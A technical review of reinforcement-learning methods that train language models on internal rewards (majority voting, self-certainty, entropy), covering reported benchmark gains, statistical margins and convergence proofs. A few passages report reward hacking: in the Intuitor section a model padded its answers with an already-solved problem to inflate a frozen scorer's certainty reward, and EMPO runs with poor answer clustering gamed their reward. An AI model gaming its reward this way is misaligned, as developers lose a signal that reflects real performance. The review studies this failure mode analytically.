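CoVo examines the reasoning steps in a response as well as its final answer. For each rollout it computes a consistency, which is high if the intermediate steps lead steadily toward the response's own final answer, and a volatility, which is high if they stray toward other answers. In the formula from He and colleagues, each rollout is a vector whose length is the consistency and whose angle is the volatility. The reward for an answer is the length of the sum of its rollouts' vectors, divided by the number of those rollouts, plus a separate term that encourages exploration. For two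 rollouts with consistency 1, the first term would be 1 if their volatilities were equal, but only 0.71 if their angles differed by 90 degrees, because the vectors would partly cancel. Since the formula divides by the number of rollouts, popularity alone doesn't raise an answer's reward, and a minority answer with steadier reasoning could outscore the majority answer. CoVo therefore addresses the main weakness of a majority vote, provided that steady reasoning is a better sign of correctness than popularity.

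Rewards can also combine methods. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, for example, builds votes from self-certainty scores. This is one of several newer rewards meant to prevent collapse.

### What each kind costs and where it applies

Voting adds almost no computation to GRPO or RLOO, which need several rollouts per prompt under any reward. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that training with four rollouts per prompt takes $13.1\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, whether the model is trained on gold rewards, agreement rewards or either of EM-RL's certainty rewards. Shafayat and colleagues likewise point out that SRT takes no more computation than the same algorithm with labels. Critics often object to the computation voting requires, but this objection applies more to the size of the group than to the vote. Li and colleagues object to TTRL's 64 responses per question,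 and He and colleagues warn of the overhead of large groups. TTRL does generate extra responses for voting, since half of its responses are used in the vote but not in the update.

A certainty reward needs only one response, so it can be used when sampling a second would take too much compute. The model already produces the required probabilities as it generates the response, so calculating the score adds almost no compute.

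The greater difference between voting and certainty rewards is which tasks they suit. Voting works only when software can tell whether two answers match. Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so Jin and colleagues use only certainty rewards in their study of code, and Agarwal and colleagues mark voting as inapplicable in their programming experiments. EMPO extends voting to short free-form answers by clustering them, but this requires a second model. Certainty rewards don't depend on matching answers, so they can also be applied to essays, though a model's confidence in an essay does not necessarily mean the essay is good.

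Where both kinds of reward apply, agreement among answers appears to be better evidence of correctness than token probabilities. Kang and colleagues selected among 64 responses from the same Llama model on the MATH test set. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, while choosing the most frequent answer gave 63.4%. Weighting each vote by the response's self-certainty rank raised accuracy to 64.1%, so token probabilities added a little information. On programming problems, where they could not hold a vote, selection by self-certainty still beat the model's default output. These results are again about selection, but they suggest that agreement is usually the more reliable reward, while token probabilities can be used on more kinds of problems.

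### Self-play: generating the questions as well

Every reward described so far requires a supply of questions, but some systems have a model write the questions too. A proposer generates problems and a solver attempts them. Because the problems come without known answers, a majority vote among the solver's attempts provides the reward. He and colleagues group three such systems, R-Zero, SQLM and SeRL, with TTRL because their solvers train on the same formula. *SeRL* (2025) states that the vote was meant to make a single response after training as accurate as a vote over many responses was before training. This aim matches the definition of sharpening, though the paper doesn't use the term.

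These systems differ in how they choose questions. SeRL filters the generated questions without rewarding the proposer. SQLM rewards the proposer for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. R-Zero rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50% and penalizes repetition.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains why 50% agreement is attractive. If half of the rollouts match the majority answer, the advantages are +1 and −1, and their average magnitude is the largest possible with rewards of 0 and 1. At 95% agreement, the average is only 0.44. But when a label wins with 50% of the vote, half of the solver's own attempts contradict it, so the questions that change the solver most also have some of the most doubtful labels.

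## Benchmark gains reported by the methods' authors

The papers that introduced internal rewards report large gains, some as large as those from gold rewards, even though the labels used in training can be wrong. They measure these gains on a handful of public benchmarks, a few of which are so small that one more correct answer raises the score by several points.

### The benchmarks and their margins of error

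GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic with 1,319 word problems. MATH500 is a sample of 500 test problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems graded into five levels of difficulty. Harder questions come from two American high-school contests, the AMC, which is open, and the AIME, which is by invitation and has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. AIME 2024 has 30 questions. The set of AMC questions varies between papers. Zuo and colleagues used 83 for TTRL, while Zhang and colleagues used 40 for EMPO.

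LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and runs the model's programs against tests. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the outputs of 800 short Python functions, each with a given input. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, most with ten options. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions. Another language model compares each response with a reference response, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for length. Some papers add GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

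If a model answers each of $n$ questions correctly with probability $p$, its score has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH500, 5.5 on 83 AMC questions, 7.9 on 40 AMC questions, and 9.1 on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on AIME is compatible with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%. Averaging several responses per question reduces the noise from sampling responses, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions is usually somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because both models face the same hard problems.

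### Intuitor in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven rollouts each. They also ran GRPO with the same settings, using gold rewards for both models and majority-vote rewards for the 3B model only. At test time they used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token. The 3B model's scores, in percent, were as follows.

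| | Before training | Intuitor | Majority-vote rewards | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 37.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 |

On MATH500, the model trained with Intuitor answered 34 more questions correctly than the starting model and 12 fewer than the model trained with gold rewards. That 2.4-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, so MATH500 can't show which reward is better. Results on the larger GSM8K set suggest a modest advantage for gold rewards. A further run with 14 rollouts per problem reached 64.4% on MATH500.

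The code results are more surprising, since the training problems were all mathematics. Training with gold rewards slightly lowered the LiveCodeBench score, while Intuitor raised it by six points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Intuitor's reward covering the whole response and not only the final answer. But the gain depended heavily on the weight of the KL penalty. The score was 15.3% at the default $\beta = 0.005$ and 13.0% at 0.01, but it fell below the starting score at 0.0001 (9.0%) and with no penalty (8.1%). Intuitor also had no clear lead over gold rewards in larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with gold rewards, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.0% and 29.6%.

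A variant trained on 3,200 programming problems from the Codeforces contest site scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the version trained on mathematics. If training on code helps no more than training on mathematics, both probably improved the score by changing how the model writes its answers, rather than by teaching it much about programming.

The 3B model wrote much longer responses under Intuitor than under gold rewards, while majority-vote rewards barely changed their length. Zhao and colleagues examined the code-trained variant's outputs for ten LiveCodeBench questions and found that the model first learned to produce valid Python and later began to reason in words before writing the program. On CRUXEval-O, models often reasoned freely before filling in the JSON block where the prompt had told them to put their reasoning. Reasoning before answering could plausibly help with both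 code benchmarks, though the LiveCodeBench sample is small.

The 1.5B model's responses became shorter with training, because the untrained model often filled its output with repetitive nonsense. Its score rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, compared with 74.7% and 56.0% under gold rewards. The initial 0.2% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, mostly reflects the model's inability to handle the chat-style prompt. On MMLU-Pro, the only benchmark for which Zhao and colleagues kept a different prompt format, the model improved only from 29.7% to 31.0%.

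The speed of the improvement also suggests that the model was learning to use existing abilities. After ten updates, Intuitor had brought the 3B model to 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, both slightly higher than its final scores. With gold rewards, the model had reached only 75.8% and 59.6% by then, but it continued to improve. Zhao and colleagues present Intuitor's early lead as faster initial learning. Intuitor's entire gain on both benchmarks came from those ten updates, which covered the first 1,280 problems.

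Intuitor could also prepare a model for training on gold rewards. One pass over MATH with Intuitor and then one with gold rewards gave 67.2% on MATH500, versus 64.4% for two passes with gold rewards. Averaging the two kinds of advantage within a single run did not help (63.2%). The differences are again close to the margin of error.

### Rewards from a fixed or an evolving model

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor's online reward, which the model computes as it trains, with a reward computed by a frozen copy of the starting model. Around update 100, the model trained on the frozen copy's reward learned to exploit it by adding a problem it had already solved after its answer to the given question, which raised the average certainty of the response. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. Training with the online reward was stable under the same conditions.

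The Intuitor paper also tested whether the trained model's confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones on MATH500. Intuitor made the model more confident overall, but its confidence separated correct from incorrect responses more clearly than that of the model trained with gold rewards. This is evidence that the reward doesn't simply make the model confident about everything, at least over a run of this length, but it doesn't show that a scorer that changes during training is safe in general. In another test, which raised self-certainty by differentiating the score directly, without advantages, accuracy rose briefly before the model collapsed.

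### EMPO and EM-RL on separate training questions

Zhang and colleagues used EMPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems from NuminaMath. They tested the models on MATH, AMC, AIME 2024, Minerva Math (university-level problems) and OlympiadBench. Average accuracy rose from 28.1% to 42.1% for the smaller model and from 30.7% to 48.1% for the larger one. Training with gold rewards instead gave averages of 42.0% and 46.8%. The NeurIPS 2025 version gives revised 7B averages of 33.7% before training and 51.6% after, a gain of about the same size.

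In the preprint, EMPO's 1.3-point lead over gold rewards in the 7B model comes from AMC, where the model answered 26 of the 40 questions correctly with EMPO and 23 with gold rewards. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 43.9% with EMPO and 44.2% with gold rewards, so the two methods are best regarded as tied.

Zhang and colleagues also applied EMPO to subjects where answers are harder to compare. They trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from Natural Reasoning, a dataset that includes physics, economics and social science, and used a small language model to group equivalent answers.

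| Model | MMLU-Pro before | EMPO | Gold rewards | Five worked examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 51.4 |

Gold rewards produced the highest scores at every model size, with a lead of 4.4 points for the 7B model and about one point for the others. The last column gives the untrained model's score with five solved examples in its prompt. These examples helped the 3B model slightly more than EMPO did, while the larger models gained more from EMPO, though the examples alone still gave them most of that improvement over the starting score.

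Two details of this experiment affect how widely its success might extend. First, the results depended on which second model grouped the answers. An earlier attempt used DeBERTa, a smaller language model, and its poor clusters led to frequent reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a real improvement. Second, although EMPO's reward used no correct answers, Zhang and colleagues used outside information to select the training questions. They removed questions with missing or long reference answers, as well as questions to which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave very long responses. A user whose questions have no reference answers could not apply the first filter.

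In the EMPO paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training mostly helps the model select reasoning it already learned in pretraining. On several benchmarks, the base 7B mathematics model caught up with both the EMPO-trained and gold-trained versions in pass@k as $k$ grew, and sometimes overtook them.

Agarwal and colleagues used EM-RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on unlabeled mathematics and programming questions. They report performance comparable to or better than that of GRPO and RLOO trained on 60,000 labeled examples. EM-RL scored higher on LeetCode programming problems, Minerva Math and AMC. They also introduced EM-INF, which reduces entropy while the model is answering. With it, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or exceeded GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Since EM-INF does not change the model's parameters, this result is further evidence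 that lowering output entropy can bring out abilities a model already has.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with entropy. When they used it as the GRPO reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model soon produced the same character for every prompt. They blame the repetitive text that the model already produced, since a repeated phrase is highly predictable. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy initially matched Intuitor's peak but declined over two passes through the data. These results do not contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues for a larger model, but they suggest that a method's success depends on the model and settings used.

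### TTRL, RENT and RLSC on the test questions

For TTRL, Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark's questions, with the answers hidden, and then tested that copy on the same questions. AIME 2024 has few questions, so the model went through them 80 times, generating 64 responses per question on each pass, for a total of 5,120 responses to every question. Training used 30 passes for AMC and 10 for MATH500.

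The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The conference version of TTRL reports this as a gain of about 211%. The same model improved from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Most of the other models Zuo and colleagues tested on GPQA-Diamond improved only slightly.

These scores average 16 sampled responses per question. With greedy decoding, AIME accuracy rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 questions. The absolute gain is almost the same as with sampling, but the relative gain falls to 159% because the starting score is higher. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's AIME accuracy rose from 7.7% to 15.8% with sampling but stayed at 20.0% with greedy decoding. Sharpening could produce this pattern by making correct answers more frequent without changing which questions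 the model gets right with greedy decoding.

Zuo and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the MATH500 test problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answers. TTRL's accuracy curve came impressively close to that run's, even though TTRL did not use the correct answers.

TTRL helped more with easy problems than with hard ones. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each difficulty level of MATH500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from harder questions. Before training, the model did about as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest, so it must have had some weakness besides mathematics. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. Intuitor's 3B model wrote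 more as it improved, but TTRL's shorter responses show that longer reasoning can't be the general explanation for gains from internal rewards.

RENT trains partly on test questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues report improvements on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC, AIME and GPQA with models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Some of the Qwen math models started with scores near zero, so part of their improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, as with Intuitor's smallest model.

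For RLSC, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 questions for only 10 or 20 steps. They report gains of 13.4 points on AIME 2024, 21.2 on MATH500 and 9.7 on AMC. Only the AIME 2024 gain was measured on the questions used for training. The larger gain on MATH500 came from a few updates on 30 unrelated problems, so it seems unlikely that the model learned much new mathematics from them.

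### Why the two protocols are not comparable

Training on test questions is legitimate here because the model never sees the answers. It could be practical for someone with a fixed batch of difficult problems and plenty of computing power. But the resulting scores measure only how much a method improves answers to the questions it trained on. Testing whether the improvement carries over to new questions requires training on questions outside the test.

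In the earlier two-problem example, sharpening raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, which would count as a 15-point gain under TTRL's protocol. Under the other protocol, a researcher would train on these two problems and test on different ones, where the gain could be zero. A higher score under TTRL's protocol therefore does not show that TTRL is a better method than EMPO or Intuitor.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on one benchmark and tested it on the others, and it improved substantially on all of them. Some of TTRL's effect therefore carries over to benchmarks the model wasn't trained on. This result is fairer to compare with EMPO's than the headline scores are, but it doesn't show whether the model got better at mathematics or at presenting answers.

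The papers also report different scores for the same model before training. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 46.7% in the TTRL paper's sampled results, 50.6% in its greedy results, and 64.8% in the EMPO preprint. After training, it reaches 83.4% with TTRL and 78.0% with EMPO. Measured from the sampled score, TTRL's gain is 36.7 points, nearly three times EMPO's 13.2. But TTRL's sampled starting score is 18.1 points lower than EMPO's, a difference larger than EMPO's entire gain. Prompts, decoding and limits on response length can all affect a starting score.

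The table lists each method's main results. Scores are percentages, and "points" are differences between percentages.

| Method | Model | Training questions | Protocol | Reported result | Result with gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 from MATH | Other questions | MATH500: 54.4 to 61.2; LiveCodeBench: 9.3 to 15.3 | 63.6; 8.5 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20,000 from NuminaMath | Other questions | Average of five benchmarks: 30.7 to 48.1 | 46.8 |
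| EMPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 18,000 from Natural Reasoning | Other questions | MMLU-Pro: 32.1 to 50.1 | 54.5 |
| EM-RL | 7B Qwen model | Mathematics and programming questions | Other questions | Comparable to gold or better | Baselines used 60,000 labeled examples |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Each benchmark's own questions | Test questions | AIME 2024: 12.9 to 40.2; MATH500: 46.7 to 83.4 | Slightly higher on MATH500 |
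| RENT | Qwen, Mistral and Llama models | Partly the benchmarks' own questions | Both | Gains on five benchmarks | — |
| RLSC | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | Test questions for AIME, other questions for the rest | AIME 2024: +13.4 points; MATH500: +21.2 points | — |

Researchers still use the test-question protocol. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) adapts models to unlabeled questions with a modified training objective. The method matches or beats the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

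### Larger models and other model families

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model trained in these experiments, from 55.8% to 83.2% on MATH500 and from 7.9% to 24.0% on AIME. The average gain over four benchmarks was larger for this model (18.7 points) than for Qwen2.5-7B (14.7 points). The Intuitor and EMPO experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues leave models with hundreds of billions of parameters to future work.

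Intuitor's original settings caused the larger Qwen2.5-7B to collapse almost immediately. Even before training, the model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and the updates reinforced this behavior. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and increased the number of rollouts to 16. The 7B model then improved from 63.6% to 75.0% on MATH500, the same score as with gold rewards, and the 14B model improved from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% with gold rewards.

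Gains are usually smaller outside the Qwen family. Under TTRL, the four Qwen2.5 models gained between 20.0 and 40.3 points on MATH500, while the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained between 1.3 and 17.7. However, these models differed in training as well as family. The Qwen2.5 models were all base models, whereas the others had already received further training and could follow instructions. Qwen3-8B, which had also received such training, gained only 7.0 points, though it started at 82.3%.

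Intuitor's results support the idea that a model's previous training matters, as well as its family. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH problems from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% for training with gold rewards, and slightly improved its scores on all five other benchmarks. A 7B version of OLMo-2, already fine-tuned on examples, rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost the same as with gold rewards. That gain is about as large as Qwen2.5-3B's. OLMo-2's training data are also public, which makes contamination easier to check. But OLMo-2 improved mostly in mathematics. Its CRUXEval-O score fell from 23.8% to 21.5%, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

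One of TTRL's results is harder to explain by improved formatting, because the model could evidently already present answers properly before TTRL began. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model already trained for long reasoning, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. The gain amounts to about five questions, so it needs confirmation on a larger benchmark, but it suggests that internal rewards can help a capable model outside the Qwen family.

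The methods fail on base models from other families. Zhang and colleagues could not get EMPO to converge on Llama 3 base models because the models' answers were too inconsistent from the start. EMPO did work on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raising average accuracy in mathematics from 20.8% to 26.3%, close to the 27.0% reached with gold rewards. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a Llama-3.2-3B base model still scored near zero on MATH after training with Intuitor. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 base models do better because their pretraining data included questions and answers written by earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen models. If so, the Qwen2.5 models had already learned much of what instruction tuning normally teaches, and their answers were consistent enough for the internal rewards to reinforce from the first update.

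## Mathematical analysis: where training on internal rewards leads

Benchmark gains come from training runs that someone chose to stop, but mathematical analysis can show where training would end if it continued. When majority voting sets the reward, the model settles on a single answer to each problem, normally the one it gave most often at the start, whether or not that answer is right. The proofs for certainty rewards are weaker, and one applies to a different update from the one GRPO makes.

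### The majority-vote update, step by step

He and colleagues begin with one prompt and one update. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates. A response $o$ has reward $r(o)=1$ if it ends in the answer that won the vote, and 0 otherwise. Hold these rewards fixed, and look for the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o) - \beta\sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_k(o)}$$

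The probabilities must add up to 1, so the maximization needs a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(o)$ to zero gives $r(o) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_k(o)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$, and solving for $\pi(o)$ gives

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{\pi_k(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before this rescaling, the update multiplies the probability of every response with the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone. If $p$ is the total probability of the winning answer under $\pi_k$, its new probability is

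$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Dividing $p'$ by $1-p'$ shows that each update multiplies the odds of the winning answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ the factor is 2.72, so an answer that starts at $p=0.4$ moves to about 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. As long as the same answer keeps winning, its odds grow without limit and $p$ approaches 1. As $p$ nears 1, each update multiplies the combined share of all other answers by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 in this example, which is the geometric convergence in the theorem.

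In the final policy, responses that end in the winning answer keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the model retains its different ways of reaching that answer but loses every other answer.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which introduced CoVo, had already stated a similar result. According to its first proposition, majority-vote rewards drive the probability of the most likely output to 1, which results in reward hacking if that output is wrong.

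### Ten problems

A small example shows how this limit affects the usual metrics. Suppose the most frequent answer has probability 0.4 on each of ten problems and is right on seven of them. On the other three, the right answer has probability 0.3. The table shows the results of applying the idealized update with $\beta=1$ to each problem separately.

| Updates | Probability of the majority answer | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | maj@k for large k |
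|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 37% | 97% | >99% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 50% | 94% | >99% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 61% | 85% | >99% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 66% | 77% | 97% | 70% |
| Limit | 1.00 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Pass@1 nearly doubles, from 0.37 to 0.70. The seven problems with a correct majority add 42 percentage points, and the other three subtract 9. Majority voting over many samples gives 0.70 throughout, because the most frequent answer to each problem never changes. Pass@k reflects the losses on the other three problems, but it falls slowly when $k$ is large. After three updates, the probability of the right answer to each of these problems has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.03, yet 64 samples still usually include it. An evaluation at large $k$ early in training could therefore miss most of the loss.

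If the majority answer is right on a fraction $f$ of problems, pass@1 starts at $0.3 + 0.1f$ and ends at $f$, so training raises it whenever $f$ is above one third. If the majority answer were right on only three of the ten problems, pass@1 would fall from 33% to 30%.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Real training does not jump to the idealized optimum. He and colleagues argue that a real update ends somewhere between $p$ and $p'$. The upper limit, $p'$, only caps the speed of training, so it cannot help to prove that $p$ reaches 1. The argument for this limit is also loose, because the optimum $\pi^*$ balances reward against distance and a large enough step could overshoot it.

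The theorem in the main text assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that $p$ increases at every update. These assumptions are not enough, because the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on increases forever and stays within the cap but converges to 0.5.

The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that each update moves $p$ at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to $p'$. This distance is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1, so $p$ cannot settle in between. One inequality in the proof is reversed, because it bounds the slowest progress by the rate that applies when $p$ is close to 1, which is the fastest rate. Using the rate at the initial $p$ instead fixes the proof without changing its conclusion. In the example with $\beta=1$ and $p=0.4$, the remaining error then shrinks by at least $0.41\,\eta_{\min}$ of its current size at each update.

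Real updates may not make this much progress near the end. A unanimous vote gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and when $p=0.99$, about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous. The final approach to certainty could therefore be slower than geometric.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training a model on four randomly chosen MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answers began with 7% to 15% of the responses. They reached 80% to 91% by the 20th update and 98.5% to 99.8% by the 50th, and none lost its lead. After the 20th update, the share of the other answers fell by roughly a third to a half every five updates, which looks geometric.

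The derivation also differs from practice in its KL penalty, which measures distance from the current policy as it changes during training, rather than from the frozen starting model. Under the usual penalty, the odds could increase by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in total, and the example with $\beta=1$ would stop at 0.64. This limit hardly matters at the penalty weights people use. For DeepSeekMath's $\beta=0.04$, the factor is about 72 billion. The default runs of He and colleagues have no KL penalty, so $\beta$ does not correspond to any setting in those runs. The theorem's $1/\beta$ is better read as a step size.

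### Does the same answer keep winning?

This theorem relies mainly on the assumption of a stable majority. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It replaces the outcome of one vote with the expected outcome over all possible votes, and proves that the policy then converges to the answer that was most likely at the start, if there is only one such answer.

The proof compares that answer, A, with any other answer B. For every group of rollouts in which B wins, there is another group with the counts of A and B exchanged, in which A wins. Since A is more probable than B, the group in which A wins is more probable too, so A has the higher expected reward. For example, if A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, a vote of eight rollouts with ties shared equally gives A an expected reward of 0.71 and B 0.29. The next policy therefore favors A more strongly, and the proof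 shows that A's lead cannot level off.

This result establishes what happens on average under exact updates. Chen and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover training on sampled votes, which is how real training works. The four-problem test uses 1,024 rollouts, which remove most of the sampling noise, but the default runs of He and colleagues use only eight. In the ten-problem example, an answer with probability 0.3 beats one with 0.4 in 29% of groups of eight and ties with it in another 16%. When the less likely answer wins, training reinforces it and changes the odds for the next vote.

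*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on this noise for problems with two possible answers. If the right answer has probability $\rho$, then a vote of $m$ rollouts disagrees with the model's true majority with probability at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

The bound falls exponentially with $m$, but it is loose. With $\rho=0.6$, it takes about 230 rollouts to guarantee an error below 1%. More rollouts help only on problems where the majority answer is correct. On the others, only sampling noise can produce a correct label. Sampling more cannot show whether the majority answer is correct.

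### The lock-in law

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that a given answer wins after many updates, which a bound on one vote does not determine. They study multiple-choice questions with single-token answers, so the policy is just a list of scores, called logits, one for each option. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. They call a question locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 0.95.

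Suppose first that each answer has its own adjustable logit, and that two answers start close together and ahead of the rest. The leading answer extends its lead on average, but each small group of rollouts adds noise. Under the lock-in law, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that a normally distributed random number exceeds the initial gap between the two logits. The standard deviation of that number is proportional to the square root of the step size. Smaller steps average the noise over more votes, which favors the leader. In one simulated example with eight rollouts per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the law, cutting the step size to a quarter would reduce this to about 15%. In the limit of very small steps, answers outside the leading pair never win.

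The model's answer to a question is decided early in training, because once one answer has a clear lead, it wins most of the votes, and each win extends the lead. When Hwang and colleagues continued some of their training runs to 300 updates, the model's answer didn't change on any of the 1,792 questions where it had locked in.

A neural network's answers share parameters, so an update that lowers one logit also moves the others. Before training, Hwang and colleagues measure these links from the model's gradients and record them in a matrix called a kernel. As the trailing options lose probability, they pull down whichever leading option is more strongly linked to them. A close runner-up can therefore become the favorite even without noise. A version of the law that ignores these links predicted the outcomes so badly that the researchers had to increase its step size by a factor of 12 to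 40 to fit the data.

The tests use 500 questions from MMLU-Pro for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompt ends just before the answer letter, so the models answer without reasoning. Training adjusts only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen model, and most runs train on a single question. Before each run, Hwang and colleagues simulated the race with the measured kernel and recorded the predicted probabilities.

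Hwang and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs in which the two leaders were expected to stay ahead of the other options, the simulation scored 0.144, a closed formula based on the same kernel scored 0.146, and the law without links between answers scored 0.243. The simulation has no fitted constants, yet it also beat a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The predicted probabilities are better at ranking questions than at giving exact odds, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that they are calibrated.

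A further 448 runs trained the model on sets of 2 to 64 questions at once. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of the questions, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% when the questions did not share parameters. These percentages overstate how often the early leader would lose on ordinary questions, because the experiment left out questions on which the model was already nearly certain. Still, the results show that the convergence theorem's assumption of a stable majority is a poor one for close questions, especially when a model trains on many at once.

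A change of leader can raise or lower accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. In the ten-problem example, suppose the runner-up won 30% of the time on every problem and was right on the three where the leader was wrong. Expected accuracy would end at 58% instead of 70%, because the model would lose, on average, 2.1 of the seven correct answers and gain 0.9 of the other three.

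### Entropy proofs for certainty rewards

Certainty rewards don't involve a vote, so analyzing them requires a different quantity. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues use policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. They offer three propositions, one for each reward they study, to show that training reduces this entropy.

The first is nearly true by definition. If the reward is negative token entropy, the expected reward is the negative of the policy entropy, so maximizing the expected reward is the same as minimizing the entropy. This equivalence holds for the objective, but GRPO follows only part of the objective's gradient.

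The second proposition concerns self-certainty, and the gap between the objective and the update matters more there. The proof assumes that every output $y$ in a set of $|\mathcal Y|$ possible outputs has its own logit $\theta_y$. It differentiates the self-certainty score directly, which gives the update

$$\Delta\theta_y = \eta\left[\pi(y) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Outputs that are more likely than average gain, and the others lose. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

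$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,\Delta\theta_y\big) = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,\pi(y)\big)$$

The covariance cannot be negative because the logarithm increases with its argument, so entropy falls. The proof is correct, but it covers an update that Intuitor does not make, because GRPO treats each score as a fixed number.

The difference is clear when each output is a single token. The output's self-certainty then depends only on the distribution it was sampled from, which all rollouts for a prompt share. They therefore get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. GRPO would leave the entropy unchanged in this setting, where the proof predicts that it falls. Differentiating the score also behaves differently in practice, and led to collapse in Zhao and colleagues' test.

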